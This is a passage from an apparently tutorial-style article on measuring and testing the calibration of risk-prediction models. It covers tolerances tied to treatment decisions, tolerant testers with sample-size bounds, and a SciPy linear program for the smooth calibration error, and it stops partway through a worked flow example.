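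Nothing comparable protects against estimates that are too low. In one of Qiao's examples, half the cases have a prediction of 1/2, a quarter 1/3 and a quarter 2/3, and the event happens half the time at each value. If every case is a coin flip, the true distance is 1/12. If each kind of case predicted at 1/2 has a fixed outcome, the distance is about 1/24, because changing some of those predictions to 1/3 or 2/3 balances the errors there. An analyst can't tell these situations apart without seeing the same kind of case more than once, so the number of cases needed for an estimate accurate in both directions grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of kinds.

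The upper distance depends only on predictions and outcomes, but it can also be hard to estimate. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, for k distinct predicted values, any estimate that improves on the square-root relation to the lower distance needs at least on the order of √k cases. As in the earlier argument, an analyst must see the same predicted value more than once. When a model gives each case a practically unique prediction, repeats are too rare to help.

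On the order of 1/a² cases are enough to estimate the smooth error to within a of its true value, even if no two cases have the same prediction. The smooth error can also be computed efficiently.

### What a small smooth error guarantees

In the two-case example, someone who acts whenever the prediction is at least 0.5 would act every time the event won't happen and never when it will. Every decision would be wrong, although the smooth error is only 0.0005. A small smooth error therefore doesn't make predictions safe to use with a sharp threshold.

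Gopalan and colleagues show that adding random noise to the predictions restores a guarantee, extending a 2025 result by Jason Hartline, Yifan Wu and Yunran Yang. Add to each prediction a random number between −σ and σ. Then consider any proper loss, which is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. No relabelling of the noisy predictions can reduce the average loss by more than a constant times

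$$\sigma + \frac{\text{smooth error}}{\sigma}$$

This sum is smallest when σ is the square root of the smooth error. In the two-case example, that is about 0.022, much larger than the 0.001 between each prediction and the threshold. The noisy predictions therefore land on either side of 0.5 almost at random. The share of wrong decisions falls from 100% to 52%, and reversing the rule would lower it by only about 4.5 more percentage points. The noise removes most of the misleading pattern, but it does not make the predictions informative.

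The guarantee is loose for errors of ordinary size. In the running example, σ would be 0.1 and the bound a constant times 0.2. Few clinics would add noise of up to ten percentage points to their risk estimates for that. Without noise, the gain from relabelling is at most a constant times the ECE, which is 0.01 in the running example. The ECE is therefore more useful for decisions when the calibration curve is smooth enough for the ECE to be estimated.

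## Deciding how much miscalibration is acceptable

An analyst must set a limit on miscalibration before using a measure of it to accept or reject a model, and no theorem supplies that limit. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, call a measure testable if an analyst can use data to check whether it is below a constant c, but they take c as given, as do Chatterjee and Barber. An analyst can base the limit on the size of the error in probability, on a decision that depends on the predictions, or on the largest loss that any user could suffer, and this choice can change whether a model passes.

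### Margins on the probability scale

A one-point error matters far more at a predicted risk of 1% than at 50%, so the tolerance depends on the scale used to set it. The table compares an absolute margin of one point, a relative margin of 10% of the prediction, and a margin weighted like the chi-square test. The weighted margin is set here to one-thirtieth of the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. All three margins allow an error of one point at a predicted risk of 10%.

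| Predicted risk | Absolute margin | Relative margin | Chi-square-weighted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.33 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| 50% | 1 point | 5 points | 1.7 points |

The running example is off by one percentage point everywhere, which just meets the absolute margin. This error exceeds the relative margin for predictions below 10%, and the weighted margin for predictions below 10% or above 90%.

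Estimating an event rate to within the weighted margin with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 cases at every risk. With the relative margin, it takes about 38,000 cases at a risk of 1% and fewer than 400 at 50%. But how easy a margin is to check has nothing to do with how much harm the miscalibration does, and Nattino's default limit isn't based on harm either.

An absolute margin suits a hospital that adds up predictions to plan its beds, because a one-point error adds the same number of unexpected patients at any risk. A relative margin suits rare, serious events, but the error it allows depends on how the analyst words the outcome. A 10% relative margin allows an error of 0.1 points in a 1% risk of death, but 9.9 points in the equivalent 99% chance of survival. A margin on the odds avoids this. If the odds can be 10% too low, the allowed error is about 0.1 points at 1% or 99%, and 2.6 points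 at 50%.

### A tolerance based on a treatment decision

Suppose a doctor treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least t. An error in the predictions then changes treatment only for people whose predicted and true risks are on opposite sides of t. If t is 20%, a patient with a predicted risk of 60% and a true risk of 75% gets the same treatment as with a perfect prediction.

Net benefit puts a value on the decisions that do change. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, explain that the choice of threshold implies how the doctor weighs the two kinds of mistake. A threshold of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, so the doctor considers one necessary treatment worth four unnecessary ones. With n patients,

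$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where true positives are treated patients who would have had the event and false positives are the other treated patients. On average, treating a person with true risk r adds (r − t)/(1 − t) true positives, after subtracting the penalty for false positives. This is zero at the threshold and small near it.

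The table applies a 20% threshold to 10,000 patients with predictions like those in the running example. The last column is the net benefit multiplied by 10,000.

| Strategy | Treated | True positives | False positives | Net true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the predictions as they are | 7,980 | 4,828 | 3,152 | 4,039.8 |
| Add 0.01 to each prediction first | 8,081 | 4,848 | 3,232 | 4,040.4 |
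| Treat everyone | 10,000 | 5,050 | 4,950 | 3,812.5 |

The error leaves 101 people untreated who should be treated. Their true risks are between 20% and 21%, so the doctor should be almost indifferent about treating them. The total loss is equivalent to 0.6 true positives per 10,000 patients, although a Hosmer-Lemeshow test on 100,000 such patients would reject the model almost every time.

For a uniform error e, the cost per patient is about

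$$\frac{f e^2}{2(1-t)}$$

where f is the density of predictions near the threshold, about 1 in the running example. The error is squared because a larger error affects more people and also makes each wrong decision worse. A five-point error would cost about 16 true positives per 10,000 patients, and a ten-point error about 63.

An analyst can use this formula to turn an acceptable loss into a tolerance. A clinic that accepts losing one true positive per 10,000 patients can tolerate an error of 1.3 points, and one that accepts losing ten can tolerate 4 points. The tolerance also depends on how the patients' predictions are distributed. If all 10,000 predictions were spread evenly between 15% and 25%, the density would be ten times higher, and the tolerance for losing one true positive would fall to 0.4 points.

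Van Calster and Vickers studied larger errors by distorting the correct risks in simulations of 500,000 patients each. They report that miscalibration always reduced net benefit, which is true of decision curves as a whole (plots of net benefit against the threshold) but not of every threshold. One overfitted model, in a population with an event rate of 20%, was correct at a predicted risk of 28%, and at that threshold it did as well as a perfectly calibrated model. Miscalibration reduced net benefit less when the model discriminated well, probably because such a model gives fewer patients a risk near the threshold.

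Some models did worse than treating everyone or treating no one when they underestimated risk at a threshold below the event rate, or overestimated it at a threshold above the event rate. When the threshold is below the event rate, treating everyone is already a good strategy, so a model can do harm by leaving people out. Underfitted models, whose predictions were too close to the average, were never harmful in this sense.

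The same pattern appears with real patients. The NICE Framingham model overestimated cardiovascular risk in British patients, and using it at thresholds of around 20% and above was worse than treating nobody. Only 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men had an event within ten years. Van Calster and Vickers also built a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict which men had only benign tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. Its calibration slope was 0.53 in 315 patients in Indiana. The model did worse than classifying everyone as benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying no one as benign at thresholds between 65% and 90%. After recalibration, it no longer did worse than these alternatives in either range.

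Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proved in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that a perfectly calibrated model can't be harmful in this sense. The people it selects for treatment at any given prediction have an average risk of at least t, so treating them does no net harm, and the people it leaves out have an average risk below t. If the calibration curve is within a margin m of the diagonal everywhere, only people with predictions within m of the threshold can get the wrong treatment decision, and each wrong decision reduces net benefit by at most m/(1 − t).

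### A bound for every decision-maker

A tolerance based on one threshold does not protect users with other thresholds. Weather services and developers of general-purpose models often don't know who will use their predictions, so they may want to limit the loss for every user.

The ECE limits how much a user can lose by relying on miscalibrated predictions. Suppose the loss is 1 − t for a missed event and t for an unnecessary action, so acting is worthwhile when the true risk is at least t. A user who acts when the prediction v is at least t makes the wrong choice only if t lies between v and the event rate q at that prediction. The extra expected loss is then |q − t|, which is at most |q − v|. Averaged over all cases, the user's extra loss compared with someone who knows the true event rate at every prediction is at most the ECE. Rossellini and colleagues prove this for any threshold.

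In the running example, the ECE is 0.01, so the loss in net benefit at a 20% threshold is at most 0.01/0.8, or 125 true positives per 10,000 patients. The actual loss is 0.6 per 10,000. The bound is loose because it also has to hold when every patient's risk is close to the threshold. If all 10,000 patients had a predicted risk of 19.9% and a true risk of 20.9%, the ECE would still be 0.01, and the loss would be about 112.

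Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the calibration decision loss as the most that recalibration can increase the payoff from any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions are available. This loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. In the running example, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.02, and the true value is about 0.0001.

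A user can lose nothing even when the ECE is large. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% makes the same choices as they would if the forecasts were 20% and 80%. Someone with a threshold of 30% would take an umbrella on the days with a 40% forecast, even though the chance is really 20%, too low to be worth it.

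Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) proved in *U-Calibration* that if forecasts have a low calibration error, no user would do much better by relying on the overall event rate instead, whatever their preferences. Minimising the Brier score alone doesn't guarantee this for all users.

Someone who acts on a sharp threshold can still make bad decisions when the smooth calibration error is small, as the two-case example showed. In a similar example from Rossellini and colleagues, the predictions lie just above and just below a threshold of 75%, each on the wrong side. The average loss is 0.375, twice what it would be if every prediction were exactly 75%.

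When the smooth error is small, gradual corrections, which change nearby predictions by similar amounts, can't improve the Brier score much. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites this earlier result and shows that it doesn't extend to all decisions: no finite sample is enough to estimate the largest gain from gradual corrections across every bounded proper loss. Adding noise, as described earlier, also protects users with sharp thresholds. But Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) proved in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* that no adjustment of individual predictions, including added noise, can give a better guarantee than the order of the square root of the distance to calibration.

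### Cutoff calibration error

The ECE protects every user but, for many models, no one can estimate it reliably. The smooth error is easy to estimate but doesn't protect users with sharp thresholds. Rossellini and colleagues proposed the cutoff calibration error as a compromise:

$$\max_{I}\ \Big|\,E\big[(Y - P)\,\mathbf{1}\{P \in I\}\big]\,\Big|$$

where I is any interval of predictions. For each interval, an analyst adds up the residuals of the cases inside it and divides by the total number of cases. The error is the largest absolute value over all intervals. In the running example, the largest comes from taking all predictions together, and it is 0.01.

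The cutoff error limits how much a user could gain by changing the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 15% affects only people whose predictions fall in the interval between the two. The gain is at most their average residual multiplied by their share of the population, and therefore at most the cutoff error. If the user may also reverse the rule and act only on low predictions, the change affects two intervals, and the limit doubles.

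The guarantee doesn't cover rules that act only on some middle range of predictions. Rossellini and colleagues consider this reasonable because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. But with this restriction, the cutoff error can be small even when individual predictions are far off. Suppose a model uses 100 equally common predicted values, which are alternately ten percentage points too high and ten too low. The ECE is 0.1, but the cutoff error is only 0.001 because neighbouring errors cancel.

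With n cases, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n of the true cutoff error with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 100,000 cases guarantee only that the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value, and guaranteeing 0.01 would take about 5 million cases. The actual sampling error is usually far smaller. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread like those in the running example, the estimate would average about 0.002 at 100,000 cases.

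A measure can't have both properties without a restriction of this kind. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with calibrated predictions spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample, practically every prediction occurs only once, so with hindsight a user could replace each prediction with its outcome. This would reduce the squared error by at least 1/9 at any sample size, even though the predictions are calibrated. A measure that covers every possible correction would count this reduction as miscalibration.

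Bairaktari and colleagues change how people use the predictions instead of limiting the corrections. Their measure bounds the loss of anyone who first rounds each prediction randomly up or down to a grid whose spacing depends on the measured error. The cutoff error covers the usual correction for overconfidence, which pulls extreme predictions towards the middle without changing their order, so their criticism that it misses overconfidence is usually wrong. Their simulations support a narrower criticism, because the cutoff error stopped tracking users' losses when the best correction changed the order of the predictions.

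### Averages can hide large errors

An average error of 0.01 can mean that predicted risks are off by one percentage point for everyone or by ten points for a tenth of patients. Suppose a model has the same spread of predictions as the running example and is correct except for predictions between 15% and 24.9%, where the true risk is ten points higher. A tenth of patients fall in that range, so the ECE is 0.01. The smooth calibration error, the cutoff error and the distance to calibration are also 0.01.

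At a 20% threshold, about 505 people whose true risks average 27.5% would go untreated under this model. The net loss is 47 true positives per 10,000 patients, compared with 0.6 in the running example. If the ten-point error affected predictions between 70% and 79.9% instead, it would cause no loss at this threshold.

Squaring the gaps before averaging separates the concentrated error (0.001) from the uniform one (0.0001). An analyst can set a second tolerance for the average error within any sizeable range of predictions. The cutoff error gives a rough limit, because the average error within a range is at most the cutoff error divided by the range's share of cases. A cutoff error of 0.01 limits the average error to ten points in a range containing a tenth of patients and two points in a range containing half of them, but it sets no limit in a range containing a hundredth.

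None of these measures can detect an error that cancels among patients with the same prediction. Suppose the model gives 1,000 people a risk of 20%, but 100 of them belong to a subgroup with a true risk of 30%, and the other 900 have a true risk of 18.9%. The overall event rate is 20%, so the calibration curve lies on the diagonal. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 25%, the subgroup misses a treatment it should get.

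To find such errors, an analyst has to compare predicted and observed risk within each subgroup. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this in their work on the calibration hierarchy, but warn that finer categories soon leave too few patients in each. At a risk of 30%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.4 percentage points in a subgroup of 1,000 and 4.6 in a subgroup of 100. A tolerance of two points is therefore realistic for a few large subgroups chosen in advance, but not for every combination of age, sex and diagnosis.

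### The objection that any tolerance is arbitrary

A tolerance of one point may be no more correct than half a point or two, but testing for exact calibration also means choosing a tolerance, namely zero. That choice is hard to defend for a model that no one expects to be perfect, and in practice the sample size then determines which errors lead to rejection.

A more serious worry is that an analyst could pick the tolerance after seeing the results. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the tolerance before the validation and stating the reason for it, such as the treatment threshold and the acceptable loss. Readers who disagree with the tolerance can then dispute that reason.

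Users can also reasonably set different tolerances for the same model. A clinic that treats patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more, and tolerates losing one true positive per 10,000 patients, would accept the model in the running example. An insurer that sets premiums from the same predictions would have to pay for 100 more events per 10,000 people than predicted, and might reject the model.

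## Testing calibration up to a tolerance

Theoretical computer scientists have studied tests with a tolerance, which they call property testing. A property tester examines a small part of a large object and decides whether the object has a certain property. It must accept objects that have the property and reject objects that are far from having it, but it may give either answer for objects in between.

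### Objects that are nearly right

*Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) describes a tester that checks whether a long list of numbers is in increasing order. It picks a few entries at random and looks for each one by binary search, starting in the middle of the list and going left or right depending on whether the number there is larger or smaller than the one it is looking for. If any search fails, the tester rejects the list. However long the list is, the tester needs only 20 searches to detect that at least 10% of the entries would have to change to put it in order.

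Suppose a list of a million numbers is in order, except that the largest number sits in the middle. A search for any number in the second half starts at the middle, finds a larger number there, moves to the first half and fails. At least one of the 20 searches will almost certainly be for a number in the second half, so the tester rejects the list, even though changing one entry would sort it. The definition allows this, because the list is neither sorted nor far from sorted.

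### Two kinds of calibration tester

Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, defined a calibration tester in the same way. It receives n independent cases, each a prediction with its outcome, and answers yes or no. The measure of error is the lower distance to calibration, the least average change in the predictions that could make them calibrated. For a chosen rejection limit R, the tester must do two things, each with probability at least 2/3:

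- accept if the distance is 0
- reject if the distance is R or more.

A tolerant tester also has an acceptance limit A, which is smaller than R. It must, again with probability at least 2/3:

- accept if the distance is A or less
- reject if the distance is R or more.

Hu and colleagues write ε₁ for the rejection limit and ε₂ for the acceptance limit, while Ron uses the same symbols the other way round.

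Suppose R is 0.05. The running example has a distance of 0.01, so it lies between perfect calibration and the rejection limit. A plain calibration tester may always accept it or always reject it. R sets the size of error that the tester must catch, but doesn't require the tester to accept smaller errors, so it is not a tolerance.

A test can meet the plain definition and still be as over-sensitive as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. One such test accepts a model if its smooth calibration error in the sample is at most 1/√n. A perfectly calibrated model passes well over two-thirds of the time. A model at distance R has a smooth error of at least R/2, and the threshold falls below that as the sample grows. So for any R above zero, the test satisfies the definition once there are enough cases. But it rejects the running example at rates close to those of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, about 5% of the time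 with 1,000 cases, half the time with 10,000, and practically always with 100,000.

A tolerant tester with an acceptance limit of 0.02 can't behave like this, because it must accept the running example at least two-thirds of the time, even with ten million cases. This holds only if the analyst keeps the limit fixed as the sample grows. If the acceptance and rejection limits were 1/√n and 2/√n, they would be about 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points at 100,000 cases, and the tester would have to reject the running example.

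Theoretical work often lets the limit shrink as the sample grows. For plain testing, Hu and colleagues look for the smallest R that any tester could handle with n cases. This R is on the order of 1/√n, and their algorithm matches it up to a constant factor. That goal is right for detecting the smallest possible error, but it makes the test stricter with every added case. An analyst who wants to know whether a model is good enough should instead use the extra cases to bring A and R closer together around a fixed tolerance.

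### How many cases a tester needs

With any method, the number of cases needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between the limits. Hu and colleagues prove this by reducing the problem to telling two coins apart.

Suppose A is 0.01 and R is 0.02, and a model predicts 0.52 for everyone in two populations. The event happens 51% of the time in the first population and 50% of the time in the second. Calibrated predictions must average to the event rate, so the model's distances from calibration are 0.01 and 0.02. A tolerant tester has to accept the model in the first population and reject it in the second. Since every prediction is the same, the tester can use only the outcomes, so its task is equivalent to distinguishing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one.

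The proof then has three steps, with g for the gap between the limits.

1. A tester that is right two-thirds of the time in both populations accepts with probability at least 2/3 in one and at most 1/3 in the other. The probability of the same event therefore differs by at least 1/3 between the two sets of n coin flips.
2. The largest such difference for any event is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. For the difference to reach 1/3, the divergence must be at least 2/9.
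3. The divergence adds up over independent flips. One flip contributes ½ log(1/(1 − 4g²)), which is at most 2.5g² when g is 0.1 or less. So 2.5ng² must be at least 2/9, and n must be at least about 0.09/g².

For a gap of one percentage point, this gives a minimum of about 890 cases. The number needed is higher, because Pinsker's inequality is not exact. The best rule is to compare the observed frequency with 50.5%, halfway between the two rates. With 1,850 cases, the standard error is 1.16 points, so the halfway mark is 0.43 standard errors from each rate and the rule is right two-thirds of the time for either coin. To be right 95% of the time for either coin, the halfway mark must be 1.645 standard errors from each rate, which takes about 27,000 cases.

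| Gap between the limits | Cases for 2/3 reliability | Cases for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 120 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 460 | 6,800 |
| 1 point | 1,850 | 27,000 |
| 0.5 points | 7,400 | 108,000 |

The figures are for predictions near 50%, where outcomes vary most. They depend almost entirely on the gap between the two limits, so distinguishing a distance of 0.01 from 0.02 takes about as many cases as distinguishing 0.05 from 0.06. If the limits were equal, no finite number of cases would be enough.

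### Estimate the distance and compare it with the midpoint

Anyone who can estimate the distance to calibration can build a tolerant tester from the estimate.

1. Choose A and R before looking at the data.
2. Collect enough cases that the estimated distance will be off by less than half the gap between A and R, with probability at least 2/3.
3. Estimate the distance.
4. Accept the model if the estimate is at or below the midpoint, (A + R)/2, and reject it otherwise.

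The test gives the right answer whenever the estimated distance is off by less than half the gap between A and R. If the true distance is at most A, the estimate falls below the midpoint and the model passes. If the true distance is at least R, the estimate falls above the midpoint and the model fails.

In Hu and colleagues' version, the sample may make the distance wrong by up to a sixth of the gap and the computer's approximate solution by up to another third, for a total of half. Their method works for any two limits and needs a number of cases proportional to 1/(R − A)². The coin argument shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Hu and colleagues don't give the constant, so the figures for specific models below come from a normal approximation.

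The clinic with a 20% treatment threshold that accepts losing ten true positives per 10,000 patients could tolerate a uniform error of 4 points. Suppose it sets R at 0.04 and A at 0.02, so the midpoint is 0.03. The table shows how often the tester would reject models whose predictions have the same spread as in the running example but are one to four points too low.

| Cases | 1 point (running example) | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
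|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.8% | 50% | 99% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 50% | over 99.99% |

The calculation assumes the estimated distance equals the average gap between outcomes and predictions. This is a close approximation when the error has the same sign everywhere, although at 1,000 cases the actual estimate would be slightly higher.

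More data now makes the running example more likely to pass. The model that is off by exactly three points is at the midpoint, so it has an even chance of passing at any sample size. The definition allows this, and some model must always be in that position. As the sample grew, a model off by 2.8 points would become more likely to pass, and one off by 3.2 points more likely to fail.

### From a tester back to an estimate

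Ron points out that, conversely, a tolerant tester can be used to estimate a distance. The first round takes the interval from 0 to 1 and runs the tester with limits of 1/3 and 2/3. If the tester accepts, the distance is below 2/3, and if it rejects, the distance is above 1/3. Either answer rules out a third of the interval, and the next round sets its limits at the thirds of what remains. If the distance is in the middle third, both answers are correct, because both possible remaining intervals contain it. Ten rounds narrow the interval to less than two percentage points if every answer is right, which requires repeating the test in each round.

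Tolerant testing therefore can't be much easier than estimating the distance, and for some properties it is far harder than plain testing. Ron cites properties of strings for which a plain tester's work depends only on the rejection limit, while a tolerant tester's grows with the length of the string.

Calibration avoids this problem if the measure is the lower distance, but not if it is the true distance. Predictions and outcomes don't determine the true distance, so in the earlier example with predictions of 40% and 60%, no test that uses only those data can have limits of 0.02 and 0.1 for it. A test that also uses each case's kind could succeed, but Qiao's lower bound on the number of cases needed to estimate the true distance would then apply to it too, apart from a modest allowance for the repeated rounds. That bound grows with the number of kinds.

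### Why smooth error needs limits a factor of four apart

The smooth calibration error is faster to compute than the lower distance, so Hu and colleagues also built a tolerant tester on it. However, the smooth error can be anywhere from half to twice the lower distance. The tester must accept a model at distance A, whose smooth error can be as high as 2A, and reject a model at distance R, whose smooth error can be as low as R/2. A threshold can separate the two only if R/2 is greater than 2A, so R must be more than four times A.

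With limits of 0.01 and 0.05 on the lower distance, models within the first limit have a smooth error of at most 0.02, and models at or beyond the second have at least 0.025. A threshold halfway between, at 0.0225, allows an error of only 0.0025 in the estimate. A test that estimates the lower distance directly allows an error of up to 0.02. If the two estimates are equally noisy, the smooth error test needs about 64 times as many cases for the same guarantee. With limits of 0.02 and 0.04, it gives no guarantee at any sample size.

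This guarantee covers the worst possible miscalibration, but most models are much easier to test. In the running example, the smooth error and the distance are both 0.01, so a tester with a threshold of 0.0225 would accept the model about 82% of the time with 1,000 cases and 99.9% of the time with 10,000.

Hu and colleagues prove that a test based on smooth error must lose a factor of at least 3/2. Combining their example with the earlier two-case example raises this lower bound to about 3.

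| Predictions when the event always happens | Predictions when it never happens | Lower distance | Smooth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.50 | at most 0.010 | 0.0150 |
| 0.472 | 0.528 | 0.028 | 0.0148 |

The second model is nearly three times as far from calibrated as the first, but its smooth error is slightly lower, so a test based on smooth error can't accept the first model and reject the second, even with unlimited data.

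### Comparison with a significance level

Goldreich and Ron (2023) remark in *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* that settling for an approximate decision "underlies all of statistics". In a power calculation, for example, a researcher picks an effect worth detecting and collects enough cases to detect it, accepting that the study may miss smaller ones. The table compares what the three kinds of test guarantee.

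| Distance from calibration | Test of exact calibration at the 5% level | Calibration tester | Tolerant tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rejects at most 5% of the time | accepts at least 2/3 of the time | accepts at least 2/3 of the time |
| Above 0, up to A | no guarantee | no guarantee | accepts at least 2/3 of the time |
| Between A and R | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| R or more | no guarantee without a power calculation | rejects at least 2/3 of the time | rejects at least 2/3 of the time |

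Both testers allow a false alarm rate of up to one in three, which few journals would accept, but they also limit how often a badly calibrated model passes. A 5% significance level limits only false alarms, so a test on 50 cases can meet that level and still pass almost every model.

Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, study tolerant testing using statisticians' usual error rates. The test must reject with probability at most α for every distribution within the tolerance, and fail to reject with probability at most β for every distribution beyond the rejection limit. One of their motivating examples is particle physics, where a theory's predictions come from simulators that are only approximately right. With enough data, a test for exact agreement would reject the simulator's predictions even if the theory were true, so physicists need a test that allows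 for the simulator's error.

With limits of 0.02 and 0.04 and predictions spread like those in the running example, a test needs about 320 cases to be right two-thirds of the time on each side. It needs about 2,600 for the more conventional 5% false alarms and 80% power, and about 4,600 to hold both error rates to 5%.

Kania and colleagues also give a rule that needs only a bound on the estimate's mean squared error. It rejects when the estimate exceeds the tolerance by more than

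$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\alpha}}$$

For α = 0.05 this is about 4.5 times the typical error of the estimate. To also miss bad models at most 5% of the time, the limits must be about 8.9 typical errors apart. If the estimate is unbiased and normally distributed, 3.3 typical errors are enough, but the rule also works when the shape of the distribution is unknown.

As the sample grows, a cutoff that controls false alarms moves down towards the tolerance, while the midpoint stays fixed. Suppose a model is off by 0.025 and is tested on 100,000 cases with an acceptance limit of 0.02. Under the normal approximation, the cutoff for 5% false alarms is 0.022, and the test rejects the model about 99% of the time. The midpoint rule, with its cutoff at 0.03, accepts it more than 99.9% of the time. Either decision is valid because the model's error lies between the acceptance and rejection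 limits. The modified Hosmer-Lemeshow test of Nattino and colleagues uses a cutoff that controls false alarms, so analysts who use it should set the limit at the largest error they consider acceptable.

### The tolerance every test has

Even a test of exact calibration has some tolerance, because it can't reliably detect errors that are too small for its sample size. Suppose a model predicts 50% for everyone and is off by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 100,000 cases, that error is 0.03 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any test result differs by at most about 0.1 between this model and a perfectly calibrated one. A test that accepts the calibrated model two-thirds of the time will therefore accept this one at least 56% of the time.

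The amount of this free tolerance depends on the test. Kania and colleagues analyse a simplified problem of testing whether d noisy measurements all have a true value of zero, where error means the sum of the absolute true values. A chi-square test, which adds up squares, can tolerate errors on the order of d^(1/4)/√n without losing power. Adding up absolute values instead raises this to √d/√n, with the same power up to a constant factor. For 100 measurements, that is about three times as much tolerance, ignoring constants. Large deviations make the sum of squares noisier but affect the sum of absolute values much less.

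The Hosmer-Lemeshow test would still reject the running example in a large enough sample if its statistic, which is also a sum of squares, were replaced with a sum of absolute gaps. The change might make the test less strict, but the tolerance shrinks as 1/√n with either statistic.

### Majority vote

The probability of 2/3 in the definitions is a convention. Any tester that meets it can become more reliable through repetition, which computer scientists call boosting. The analyst splits the data into separate batches, runs the tester on each, and takes the majority answer. If the tester is right two-thirds of the time on each batch, the majority answer is right 74% of the time with three batches and 95% of the time with 23. Ron notes that the number of batches needed for a failure rate of γ grows only in proportion to log(1/γ), so going from one failure in 20 to one in 400 roughly doubles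 it.

The batches must contain different cases. Running the tester 23 times on the same data would give the same answer 23 times.

Voting wastes some information because each batch counts only as a yes or no, however clear its result was. In the coin problem, voting uses 23 batches of 1,850 cases, about 43,000 in total, while a single test on the pooled data reaches 95% reliability with 27,000. Pooling is therefore better when the estimate can be rerun on all the data. Voting is useful mainly in proofs and for testers that give only a yes or no.

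A majority vote also makes the tester's result more consistent for models between the limits, but not more meaningful. If the tester rejects such a model 60% of the time on one batch, a majority vote over 23 batches rejects it about 84% of the time.

Voting over batches of a fixed size can give even a test of exact calibration a tolerance. That tolerance depends on the batch size, just as it depends on the subset size when an analyst tests random subsets. With enough batches, a majority vote of Hosmer-Lemeshow tests will almost surely accept the running example as calibrated if each batch has 10,000 cases and reject it if each has 20,000.

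## Computing the test from data

A tolerant tester needs the smooth calibration error or the lower distance of the sample, and both take some work to compute.

### One weight per case

Sort the n cases by prediction, so that v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ, and let yᵢ be the outcome of case i. The smooth error of the sample is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i - v_i)$$

where each weight wᵢ is between −1 and 1, and no two weights differ by more than the difference between their predictions. This is a linear program, because the sum and all the limits are linear in the weights, so general-purpose software can solve it.

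A sample of 100,000 cases has about 5 billion pairs, but only the 99,999 pairs of neighbours need a limit. If w₁ and w₂ differ by at most v₂ − v₁, and w₂ and w₃ by at most v₃ − v₂, then w₁ and w₃ differ by at most v₃ − v₁. The same argument covers pairs further apart.

The table shows the best weights for five invented cases.

| Case | Prediction | Outcome | Residual | Best weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
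| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | | 0.7 | | 0.76 |

The smooth error is 0.76/5, or 0.152. Cases 1 and 3 have negative residuals, so their weights should be as low as possible, but the prediction for case 2 is only 0.2 away from that for case 1 and 0.1 away from that for case 3, which limits how far their weights can fall below the weight for case 2. If every case had a weight of 1, the result would be 0.14, the gap between the event rate (60%) and the average prediction (46%). With no limit on the differences between weights, it would be 0.34.

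For a few thousand cases, Python's SciPy library is enough:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linprog
from scipy.sparse import diags, vstack

def smooth_error(v, y):
    order = np.argsort(v)
    v, y = np.asarray(v)[order], np.asarray(y)[order]
    n = len(v)
    D = diags([-np.ones(n-1), np.ones(n-1)], [0, 1], shape=(n-1, n))
    gaps = np.diff(v)
    result = linprog(-(y - v) / n, A_ub=vstack([D, -D]),
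                     b_ub=np.concatenate([gaps, gaps]), bounds=(-1, 1))
    return -result.fun
```

### The same problem as a flow

Hu and colleagues turn the linear program into a minimum-cost flow problem, where the goal is to find the cheapest way to ship goods through a network. Each positive residual is a surplus and each negative residual a shortage. The cases form a path in order of prediction, and shipping one unit between neighbours costs the difference between their predictions. Every case is also linked directly to a central hub, and these links form a star. The hub can absorb or supply any amount at a cost of 1 per unit.

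The cheapest plan for the five cases is:

- ship 0.1 from case 2 to case 1, at a cost of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- ship 0.4 from case 2 to case 3, at a cost of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
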